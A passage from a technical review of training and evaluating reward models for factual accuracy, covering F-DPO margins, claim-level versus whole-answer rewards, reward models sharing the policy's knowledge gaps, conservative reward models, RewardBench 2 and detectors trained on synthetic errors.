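If the labels are the same, this is ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$ but did not report $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the software library they used, the required lead is 10 points on the scale of the reward. The size of the gradient is $\beta$ times the following factor:

| Movement towards the chosen answer, $d$ | No margin | $\lambda = 20$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
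|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

A margin of 100 only doubles the gradient at the start of training, but the gradient then stays near its maximum while that of ordinary pairs fades. This would explain why Chaduvula and colleagues saw similar results for margins from 50 to 100. Mislabelled pairs also don't come to dominate training, because the correctly labelled ones keep their influence too.

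The drawback is that training almost never finishes with a factual pair. At $d = 100$, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$. Two long answers with different wording can reach that margin through small changes in the probabilities of many words. If two answers differ only in a year, nearly all the change has to come from the probabilities of a few digits, so such a large margin is a poor fit for minimal edits.

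With F-DPO, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.424 to 0.084, or from 42.4% of answers to 8.4%. Compared with the untrained models, which have 1 to 14 billion parameters, the rate fell in six of the seven but rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-2-2B. For some models, they also tested the swapping of labels and the margin separately:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
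| None | 42.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 30.2% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| DPO with swapped labels | 28.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Margin only | 15.0% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Both (F-DPO) | 8.4% | 0.8% | 6.8% |

The margin accounts for most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B and none of it for Gemma-2-9B. It may also effectively remove some pairs from training. Without swapping, a pair with a hallucinated chosen answer has a label difference of −1, so the formula adds 100 to $d$ instead of subtracting it, which reduces the pair's gradient almost to zero.

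### How far to trust the F-DPO results

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the trained models. If it treats a popular misconception as correct, the labels won't discourage the error and the evaluation won't count it. The labelling prompt classes even vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, while the grading prompt calls for leniency, but the same gaps in the model's knowledge affect both tasks. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, which is reassuring about the average answer but doesn't rule out errors common to the labels and the grades.

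The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also seems to have scored more than factuality. When a model agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, the judge gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer promoted illegal acts. It gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests more often rather than from making fewer false statements.

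TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers, so scoring them requires no judge. On 500 questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the single correct answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. On the version with several true answers, F-DPO raised the score from 35.7% to 53.1%. This suggests that the model became better at rejecting misconceptions, though not necessarily at recalling obscure names or dates.

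On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the improvement mostly disappeared. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, with GPT-4o-mini again as the judge. The low starting rate left little room for improvement, but the large gain on the developers' own test data evidently doesn't extend to all test sets.

Similar methods have also done poorly in independent tests. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five of them, not including F-DPO, and trained each on Llama-3.1-8B. None produced a substantial gain in factuality over the untrained model. The reproductions used smaller training budgets than the original papers, so the methods might do better at full scale.

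### One score per answer or one per claim

F-DPO gives an answer with one false claim the same label as an answer with ten. The alternative is to score each claim and then combine the scores. Manufactured errors are convenient for this, because the developer already knows which claim is false. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each claim is true:

| Answer | Average | Lowest | Product |
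|---|---|---|---|
| 9 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10 claims at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 20 claims at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Averaging the claim scores hides one serious error among many true claims. Using the lowest score reveals that error but ignores any others. Multiplying the scores estimates the chance that the whole answer is true, assuming errors are independent, so it penalises longer answers even when no claim looks suspicious.

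Claim-level training is also imbalanced, because most claims in a typical answer are true and a model can do well by accepting them all. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a reward model that judges answers sentence by sentence. During reinforcement learning, the model got better at detecting incorrect sentences only when it earned an extra reward for finding them. A model can also fail by rejecting everything. *EAVer* (2026), which describes an agent that checks long answers, guards against this with 405 pairs that correct a wrongly accepted claim and 389 that correct a wrongly rejected one. The two responses in each pair differ only in the verdict.

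The choice between whole-answer and claim-level scores also affects which statements the policy learns to avoid. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer normally gets the same advantage. With four answers of ten claims each, the two kinds of reward work out as follows:

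| True claims | Reward: share true | Advantage | Reward: all or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | +1.09 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 0.9 | +0.78 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reward is the share of true claims, the second answer has a positive advantage, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the false claim. With the all-or-nothing reward, training makes the whole answer less likely, including its nine true claims. Over many samples, the policy can still learn to prefer the true claims, because they also appear in fully correct answers, which are rewarded, and the false claim never does. But if every answer in the group contains an error, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

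Chen, Asai and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-8B with a judge that looked up evidence. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 40.6% when the reward was the share of supported claims. The second reward lowered general quality much more. The model's AlpacaEval score, which here measures how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with that reward, compared with 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

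The rewards also differed in what they counted as an error: the all-or-nothing judge penalised only contradictions, while the claim-level judge also penalised unsupported claims. However, AlpacaEval scores also fell when the researchers changed the claim-level reward to penalise only contradictions, and when they made it pass-or-fail. Judging the answer as a whole therefore seems to have helped in itself.

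Other developers also score individual claims but combine the scores differently. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding accuracy alone can make answers less detailed or less relevant, so it added reward terms for detail and relevance. According to Amatya and colleagues, its accuracy term is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total. At 90% accuracy, this gives 0.82 for 10 claims and 0.86 for 20, so it slightly favours longer answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. If a true claim earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.4, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when the claim has more than a 40% chance of being true.

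These formulas combine the claim scores into a single number, which doesn't show where the error is. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that when only a few tokens decide a reward, spreading it evenly across all tokens gives those few only a small share of the credit. Its experiments cover tasks such as database queries, but a false year in a long answer poses the same problem. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, the factuality reward applies only to the words of the claims, not to the model's reasoning about its confidence. *Beyond Math and Code* goes further and gives each sentence its own reward in addition to the reward for the whole answer. The sentence with the wrong year can then lose credit while the correct sentences around it keep theirs.

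## What a reward model can judge from memory

A reward model can penalise the sentence with the wrong year only if it can recognise that the year is wrong. A closed-book reward model has to rely on the facts stored in its weights. Developers often build it from the same base model as the policy, or from one trained on similar text, so the two are likely to lack the same facts. The reward model may therefore be least able to detect the errors that the policy is most likely to make.

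### The shared-belief argument

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. It is a thought experiment, not a measured result, and it assumes that:

1. the reward model gives every answer the same probability as the policy does;
2. its score is the logarithm of that probability;
3. the two answers in a pair differ in only one fact;
4. natural errors are samples from the policy, while an editor picks injected errors without regard to the policy's probabilities.

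The Bradley-Terry formula then reduces to

$$P(\text{true} \succ \text{false}) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}}+p_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose a user asks when Robin Collins, who is listed last on the 1968 pulsar paper, was born. The policy gives the true year a probability of 0.30.

| Rejected answer | Its probability | Preference for the true year |
|---|---|---|
| A year that an editor picked at random | 0.001 | 0.30 / 0.301 = 0.997 |
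| The policy's favourite wrong year | 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 |

The reward model will almost certainly reject the random year, but it scores the policy's most common error above the correct year, so comparing the two scores always selects the wrong one. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would change the 0.40 but not the order.

The most common wrong year also matters most in training, because 64% of the policy's wrong answers (0.45 out of 0.70) would name it. Even if the reward model were certain to reject every other wrong answer, its average preference for the truth over the policy's errors would be only 0.61.

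Malik and colleagues' finding that natural errors were the hardest for reward models fits the argument, but it doesn't test the assumptions.

### How far models share their errors

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. But the overlap is far from complete. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a set of ten language-model judges, with higher values among the most accurate ones. Identical beliefs are therefore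 an extreme case, and a reward model and policy come closest to it when they share a base model.

Some evidence also supports treating the score as a log probability. The judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tended to favour text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A reward model trained on preference pairs also learns about other qualities, so its scores will follow probability only loosely.

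The closest measured counterpart to the 0.40 comes from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had models judge their own answers against another model's when exactly one of the two was correct. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 73% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

A judge's preference for its own answers may not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judge's uncertainty about the question. The shared-belief argument holds under either explanation, because it requires only that the judge be weak on the questions the policy gets wrong.

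### What should narrow the gap

If the reward model has learned more facts than the policy, it can reject the policy's most common error. Suppose it assigns probability 0.80 to Collins's true year and 0.10 to the policy's most common wrong year. It then prefers the true year to that wrong year with probability 0.89 instead of 0.40. The probability that it prefers the true year to the random year barely changes, from 0.997 to 0.999. A larger model from another developer is a reasonable choice of reward model, although the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found limit how much it can help.

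Drawing negatives from the policy's likely mistakes also closes the gap, but only by making the injected errors harder to detect. If the editor uses the wrong year the policy is most likely to generate, the preference for the truth is 0.40 for both kinds of error. Training on that pair can teach the reward model Collins's birth year, but not anyone else's. A tendency to give lower scores to details the reward model is uncertain about might carry over to other people.

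Evidence helps more directly, because the reward model can compare the answer with a text. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o's grades agreed with human grades on questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance. The agreement score was 0.46 on questions GPT-4o could answer itself and 0.21 on those it could not. Giving GPT-4o a human-written reference answer raised the 0.21 to 0.67.

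A judge can still rely on its memory instead of the evidence it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to science questions with random wrong ones and asked judges to grade by them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer judges may largely avoid this problem.

### Where the argument fails

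Many errors come from random sampling, even though the policy assigns a higher probability to the truth. If it assigns 0.80 to the true year and 0.10 to a particular wrong year, it will still produce that wrong year in about one answer out of ten. A reward model with the same probabilities prefers the true year to that wrong one with probability 0.89. It can therefore detect such errors without any information that the policy lacks.

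Models can also recognise facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They asked the models either to supply the answer or to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. All the models learned to judge answers before they learned to supply them, and for a time some judged well above chance while almost never producing the answer. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition.

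Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they asked about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When the training data had very little coverage of a fact, the models could neither give the answer nor judge a proposed one. With more coverage they could judge an answer but not give it, and with a great deal they could do both. A reward model might therefore detect errors about facts in the middle group even if it comes from the same base model as the policy.

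This evidence is weaker for natural errors than it looks, because researchers chose which wrong answers the models judged. A model that rejects a corrupted basketball score might still accept the wrong score it would have guessed itself. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained a model on a changed fact, it gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A reward model that did the same would give outdated answers high scores.

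### Generating errors and classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a language model that is bad at classifying statements as valid must also generate errors. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. The classification test consists half of valid texts from the training distribution $p$ and half of errors drawn uniformly from $E$. To turn a language model $\hat p$ into a classifier, they accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on this test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in what the model generates satisfies

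$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of accepted texts. It measures calibration as the difference between the probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their actual share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of valid texts that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts:

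$$2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = \bigl(1-p(A)\bigr) + \frac{|A\cap E|}{|E|}$$

Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates accepted errors with probability at least equal to the last term. It generates rejected texts with probability $1-\hat p(A)$, which differs from $1-p(A)$ by at most $\delta$. Each rejected text has probability at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this total, and the rest are errors. Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

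For questions with separate sets of answers, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 20% of the test and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 38% of its answers are wrong.

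The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. The bound is informative only if wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones and $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, but reinforcement learning may not, so the result mainly concerns base models. Even a base model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be poorly calibrated. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper also extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023): if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

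The uniformly drawn errors resemble injected ones, because the draw ignores which wrong answers the model finds likely. Suppose each question has 100 possible birth years, and the model gives 0.45 to one, 0.30 to another and shares the remaining 0.25 equally among the other 98. Suppose also that it is well calibrated, so its top choice is right for 45% of people and its second choice for 30%. The classifier accepts only these two years, and the kind of error makes a large difference:

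| Source of the wrong years | Share that the classifier rejects |
|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from the 99 wrong years | 98.7% |
| Sampled from the model itself | 35% |

The model misclassifies 13% of Kalai and colleagues' test, mostly by rejecting true years outside its top two. The bound implies that at least 25% of its answers are wrong, and the actual figure is 71%. Poor classification guarantees errors, but a model that rejects nearly all uniformly drawn errors may still make many errors and fail to detect its own.

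### Learning to guess

A reward model trained on unfamiliar facts can also learn to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* with Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards. They trained it to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, using two versions of the training data. In both, half of the answers about familiar facts were correct. The answers about unfamiliar facts were all correct in one version and all incorrect in the other.

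On familiar test questions, both reward models separated correct answers from incorrect ones. As the questions became less familiar, one model's predictions moved towards 1 and the other's towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct. Each had learned a "blind guess" that matched the labels of its unfamiliar training examples.

Training on pairs has no equivalent default score, because only the difference between the two scores matters. If the reward model hasn't already learned the fact, it can lower the loss only by memorising the pair or by using a cue unrelated to the truth.

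Training can strongly favor such cues, as it can with edits that leave an answer true. Suppose a reward model scores the true answer 4 points higher in 600 pairs whose facts it knows, and scores both answers equally in 400 others. Those 400 pairs account for 96% of the total loss. If the true year is the later one in 60% of them, a preference for later years could reduce the loss by about 8, while improvement on the 600 known facts could reduce it by at most 10.9. The cue would also raise accuracy on test pairs made in the same way, so guessing could be mistaken for knowledge.

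Before training, a developer can look for facts the reward model's base model doesn't know by asking it about each one several times. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers per trivia question and counted the wrong ones. Because models can recognise facts that they can't recall, the developer should also ask the model whether the true answer is correct and whether the false answer replacing it is correct.

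Dropping every unknown pair would remove the pressure to guess, but the reward model would get no training on unfamiliar facts. The alternative is to change the chosen response. If the base model doesn't know when Collins was born, the chosen response can omit the year or admit uncertainty, while the rejected one states a wrong year.

### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for reward models that score answers directly. They argued that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, because reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model scores too highly, while an underestimate only discourages a true statement. They called a reward model "conservative" if it avoids overestimating unfamiliar answers.

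In one experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies and plot summaries, and FActScore counted the true and false facts in each. A true fact earned 2 points and a false one lost 3, so stating a fact raised the expected score only if it had more than a 60% chance of being true. The reward model was trained from the same Llama 2 7B, so subjects unfamiliar to it were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the answers, which usually got them wrong. Most unfamiliar examples therefore had low scores, and the reward model learned to guess low when it didn't know the subject.

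For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same prompts. GPT-3.5 knew things that Llama 2 7B did not, so some unfamiliar answers had high scores. This reward model greatly overestimated answers about unfamiliar subjects. The policies trained against the two reward models also differed in the share of their facts that were true:

| Training of the policy | Biographies | Plot summaries |
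|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement-learning policies stated about the same number of true facts, so the conservative one improved mainly by stating fewer false ones. Caution may not fully explain the improvement, because the conservative reward model had trained on answers much like those it would later score, while the standard one had trained on another model's writing. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final grades.

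Manufactured pairs can create the same problem as GPT-3.5's answers. If the chosen responses come from an encyclopedia or a stronger model, many will contain true details that the reward model can't verify, and it may learn to reward unfamiliar detail. A conservative reward model has the opposite weakness of giving low scores to obscure truths.

### A truthfulness reward model

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a reward model on its own base model's output, but they scored individual claims. They built it for Qwen2.5 models in four steps:

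1. The base model answers each question eight times, with settings that make the answers vary.
2. Another model splits the answers into separate claims.
3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compares each claim with Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or undecided.
4. The base model trains on the supported and refuted claims, in a ratio of two to one, to estimate the probability that a claim is true.

The finished model needs no search during reinforcement learning, which was the main reason for building it. Computing the rewards for one training step, including a separate check of which known facts an answer covers, took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

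On 3,000 test claims for each size of model, half of them refuted, the reward models had the following accuracy:

| Size of model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 78.1% | 81.9% |
| 14 billion | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| 32 billion | 82.0% | 83.3% |

The gains from training are small, which suggests that training mostly improved the use of knowledge the base model already had. Accuracy above 80% shows that a model can recognise many of its own false claims. Some of these claims probably came from the varied sampling, which would have produced errors even on facts the model had learned. The test is also easier than choosing between two birth years for Collins, because its true and false claims concern different facts. A model can therefore do well by giving lower scores to obscure or very specific claims.

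The truthfulness reward made the policy too cautious when used alone. On LongWiki, a test of long answers, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of correct claims rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but its recall score, which measures how many correct facts an answer contains, fell from 0.66 to 0.37. Li and colleagues therefore combined the truthfulness reward with rewards for covering facts that Wikipedia supported and for stating them correctly.

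The training data also leave out the claims that are hardest to judge, those that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. For the 14-billion-parameter model, there were about 115,000 of these, compared with 552,000 supported claims and 26,000 refuted ones. Invented claims about obscure people probably fall mostly into the excluded group, because Wikipedia contains nothing that refutes them. The reward model's scores for such claims therefore depend on how it generalises from better-documented facts.

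## Testing whether the reward model detects real errors

A reward model trained on manufactured pairs usually does well on new pairs of the same kind, but it may still miss the errors its policy makes. A developer can check this with a series of tests in which the errors become less and less like the training data. The test at which accuracy falls gives a clue to what the reward model learned instead of the facts.

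### Five tests of rising difficulty

Suppose the training pairs contain swapped names and dates, and a Qwen model wrote all the false answers. In every test, the reward model has to score a true answer above a false one:

| Test | Where the false answers come from | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | The same edits by the same Qwen model, on subjects absent from training | The reward model memorised the training pairs |
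| New editing rule | An edit absent from training, such as reversing who supervised whom | It learned to spot swapped names and dates, but not false statements in general |
| New error-writing model | The same edits by a Llama or Mistral model | It recognises Qwen's phrasing |
| Other models' natural errors | Wrong answers that several models gave while trying to answer | Injected errors are easier, or occur in the wrong places |
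| On-policy errors | Wrong answers from the policy itself | The reward model lacks the same facts as the policy |

The test with a new rule and the test with a new error-writing model each change one thing, so the developer should compare each result with the result on new questions. In the on-policy test, the policy should ideally write the true answers too, so that both answers in a pair have the same style.

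Natural errors usually occur on harder questions than injected errors do, so a reward model may be less accurate on natural errors because of the questions and not because the policy made the errors. Using the same questions for both rules out this explanation. If the policy gives a wrong birth year for Robin Collins, an editor can put a different wrong year into the true answer, so that both pairs test the same fact. A reward model that rejects only the editor's year scores the policy's error as more plausible, as the shared-belief argument predicts. One that accepts both years probably hasn't learned when Collins was born.

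Another useful test is whether the reward model detects errors that a model makes because the experimenter withheld a document. Belikova and Rykov place these errors between injected and natural ones. If the reward model detects them but misses on-policy errors, the problem is not machine-written guesses in general.

Someone has to check the natural errors against evidence, because a language model labelling them from memory would probably miss many of the same ones as the reward model. The tests also need to be large, because even with 500 pairs in each and an accuracy near 80%, a difference of less than about 5 points between them could easily be chance.

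### False alarms on true answers

A reward model can score well on pairs of true and false answers and still penalize unfamiliar facts, especially if every true answer in the test is a plain, well-known statement. The developer therefore has to measure how often the model treats a true answer as false.

A reward model gives no verdict of "false", and its scores for different questions are not comparable, so the developer needs a reference point for each question. One option is to take a plain true answer, a second true answer and a false one, and count an answer as flagged if its score is more than 1 point below that of the plain answer. Two reward models could then look like this:

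| Reward model | False answers flagged | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 60% |

Two reward models can detect the same share of errors even though only one is fit for use, because the other also penalizes true answers. The test should therefore include additional true answers with features that the reward model might wrongly penalize, such as little-known facts, untidy but correct references, and both cautious and confident wording.

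*RewardBench 2* includes a similar test for a different purpose. Its "Ties" section has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The same measure would work for factual errors and needs no fixed threshold.

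### RewardBench 2

The factuality section of *RewardBench 2* provides direct evidence, because it tests reward models and includes natural errors. It has 475 questions that people had put to chatbots. Each comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model succeeds if it gives the accurate answer the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Malik and colleagues built the section as follows:

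1. Nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied both ordinary answers and, on instruction, subtly false ones.
2. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate.
3. The researchers combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. If its choice differed from GPT-4o's, the researchers dropped the question, which removed about 30% of them.

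Malik and colleagues also built versions in which the rejected answers contained only natural errors, only induced errors (written on instruction), or a mixture. Reward models found the version with only natural errors the hardest. The researchers concluded that reward models are good at spotting induced errors, but they published no scores for the three versions, so the size of the difference is unknown. Some of the induced errors may have been easy to spot. One rejected answer in the benchmark, about cricket, mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes.

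Natural errors alone would have left too few questions, so the finished section mixes natural and induced errors. The paper reports 213 natural and 269 induced "completions", but these figures most likely count questions, because they add up to 482 and the section's 475 questions need 1,425 rejected answers. Either way, more than half of the section consists of induced errors, which are easier. Its single score doesn't show how a reward model does on natural errors, so a developer would learn more from separate scores.

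Another comparison tested whether it matters if all four answers to a question come from the same model or from different models. The two versions showed no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on them correlated at above 0.85. Differences in style between the nine models therefore don't seem to reveal which answer is right.

The labels are a more serious limitation. The published procedure has no lookup step, so both judges relied on memory. An error that GPT-4o missed could not appear in a rejected answer. If Claude missed it too, it could appear in the chosen answer, and a reward model that recognised the error would lose credit for rejecting that answer. The researchers spot-checked some examples, but that would catch only part of the problem. The test therefore leaves out many of the errors that are hardest for language models to recognise, and natural errors are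 probably harder for reward models than the test suggests.

### How training data changed the factuality score

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models of their own on two collections of preference pairs. The Tülu collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives factuality scores for the best reward model from each combination of starting model and data:

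| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B SFT | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Tülu 8B DPO | 72.6% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| Tülu 8B RL | 72.4% | 60.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |

The Tülu data gave a higher factuality score in all five cases, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. With 475 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the difference. But the Skywork data gave a higher average across the benchmark's six sections in all five cases, because it helped with safety and staying on topic. A developer who chose the training data by the average would have got a reward model worse at detecting factual errors.

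The comparison doesn't show what made the Tülu data better. The Tülu collection is more than three times as large, and the researchers found that using only part of either collection lowered performance. GPT-4o also labelled both the Tülu pairs and the benchmark's answers. A reward model that had learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments, including the mistaken ones, would do better on this benchmark but might not do better when answers are checked against evidence.

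Larger models also did better, as one would expect if stored knowledge limits a closed-book reward model. With both collections, moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the factuality score from 73.3% to 80.8% for Tülu SFT and from 74.3% to 81.3% for Llama Instruct. Size isn't the only factor, though. Among existing models in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.6%, compared with 75.5% for Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

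### What the benchmark predicts

A test of real errors should also predict how well a reward model works in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, on subjects including mathematics, coding and factual recall. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on this task. Of the benchmark's six sections, factuality had the strongest correlation.

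The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. The researchers trained Tülu 8B SFT, which initially scored 54.1 on nine general tests, against 17 different reward models. Nine of these were built from Tülu models and trained on suitable questions. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine raised the policy's score to about 60. Three others, built from Llama 8B Instruct, scored higher on the benchmark (69.4 to 72.9) and were the best of the 17 at choosing among finished answers, but the policies trained against them reached only 54.5 to 56.4.

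This result complicates the case for using a reward model from a different family, which might know facts that the policy doesn't. The nine tests cover general ability, so they don't show that the Llama reward models were worse at detecting factual errors. Still, the result means that a developer can't rely on a benchmark score alone and should test the reward model with the intended policy.

Another experiment in the paper also supports testing on-policy errors. Eight language models answered 977 prompts, and different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models tended to rank the output of their own base model, or of its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did, even when the reward models being compared were trained on the same data. The experiment didn't check whether the favoured answers were true, but a reward model with this tendency may rate the answers of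 a policy from its own family too highly.

### Detectors trained on synthetic summaries

The remaining evidence comes from detectors, which label a text or its words as right or wrong, usually by comparing the text with a source. This evidence is only indirect, because neither Malik and colleagues nor the studies below trained a reward model on injected errors and then tested it on natural ones. A closed-book reward model has no source to consult, so its task is harder in that respect, but it only has to rank two answers and needs no threshold for labelling one wrong.

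In 2021, Goyal and Durrett tested how well synthetic training data prepares a detector for the errors of real summarisers. They made false summaries in two ways. One used FactCC's rules, such as swapping names and numbers. The other took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best attempt at rewording a correct summary, on the assumption that such attempts often introduce mistakes. They trained three types of detector on each and measured accuracy with both classes weighted equally, so that guessing scores 50%. The ranges cover the three types:

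| News dataset | Training errors | New synthetic errors | Real summarisers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rule-based edits | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Poor paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum | Rule-based edits | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum | Poor paraphrases | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, detectors that were nearly perfect on synthetic errors could hardly detect real ones. Paraphrases written by a language model did no better than rule-based errors, so using a language model was not enough to make the errors realistic.

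The kinds of error differed greatly between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. XSum's very short summaries often combine distant parts of an article. Goyal and Durrett found that 60% of the errors in one model's XSum summaries added information absent from the article. A rule that swaps two names from the same article never produces such an error. Errors in CNN/Daily Mail summaries mostly came from shortening or merging sentences, which garbled facts that were in the article.

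Training on real errors from 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries greatly improved accuracy on real XSum errors, to between 66% and 79%, even though the synthetic training sets were at least 20 times as large. The most accurate detector was trained on labels that marked which words were wrong. The improvement didn't carry over to CNN/Daily Mail, where the best detector reached only 55.9%, so real errors from one task can apparently be as unhelpful for another as synthetic errors.

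Errors from other models doing the same task were much more useful. Goyal and Durrett trained detectors on the XSum errors of several summarisers and tested them on a summariser left out of the training data. Adding 200 examples from that summariser changed accuracy by less than 3 points in all four cases, and slightly lowered it in three. This suggests that natural errors from other models could partly replace on-policy errors when training a reward model, if the questions are similar. However, the four summarisers had all learned from the same dataset, which probably made their errors unusually alike.

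In the same study, accuracy on synthetic errors in CNN/Daily Mail rose steadily as training continued, while accuracy on real errors fluctuated. Using synthetic errors to decide when to stop training is therefore risky. A developer who saves several versions of a reward model should choose among them using a small set of real errors, and keep a separate set for the final test.

These detectors had only about 110 million parameters, so larger ones may generalise better. Results are more mixed for citation checkers, which can look references up. CiteTracer did well on both synthetic and real-world fake citations, but several of the models tested in *CiteAudit* did much worse on the real-world ones.

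### The gap on image captions

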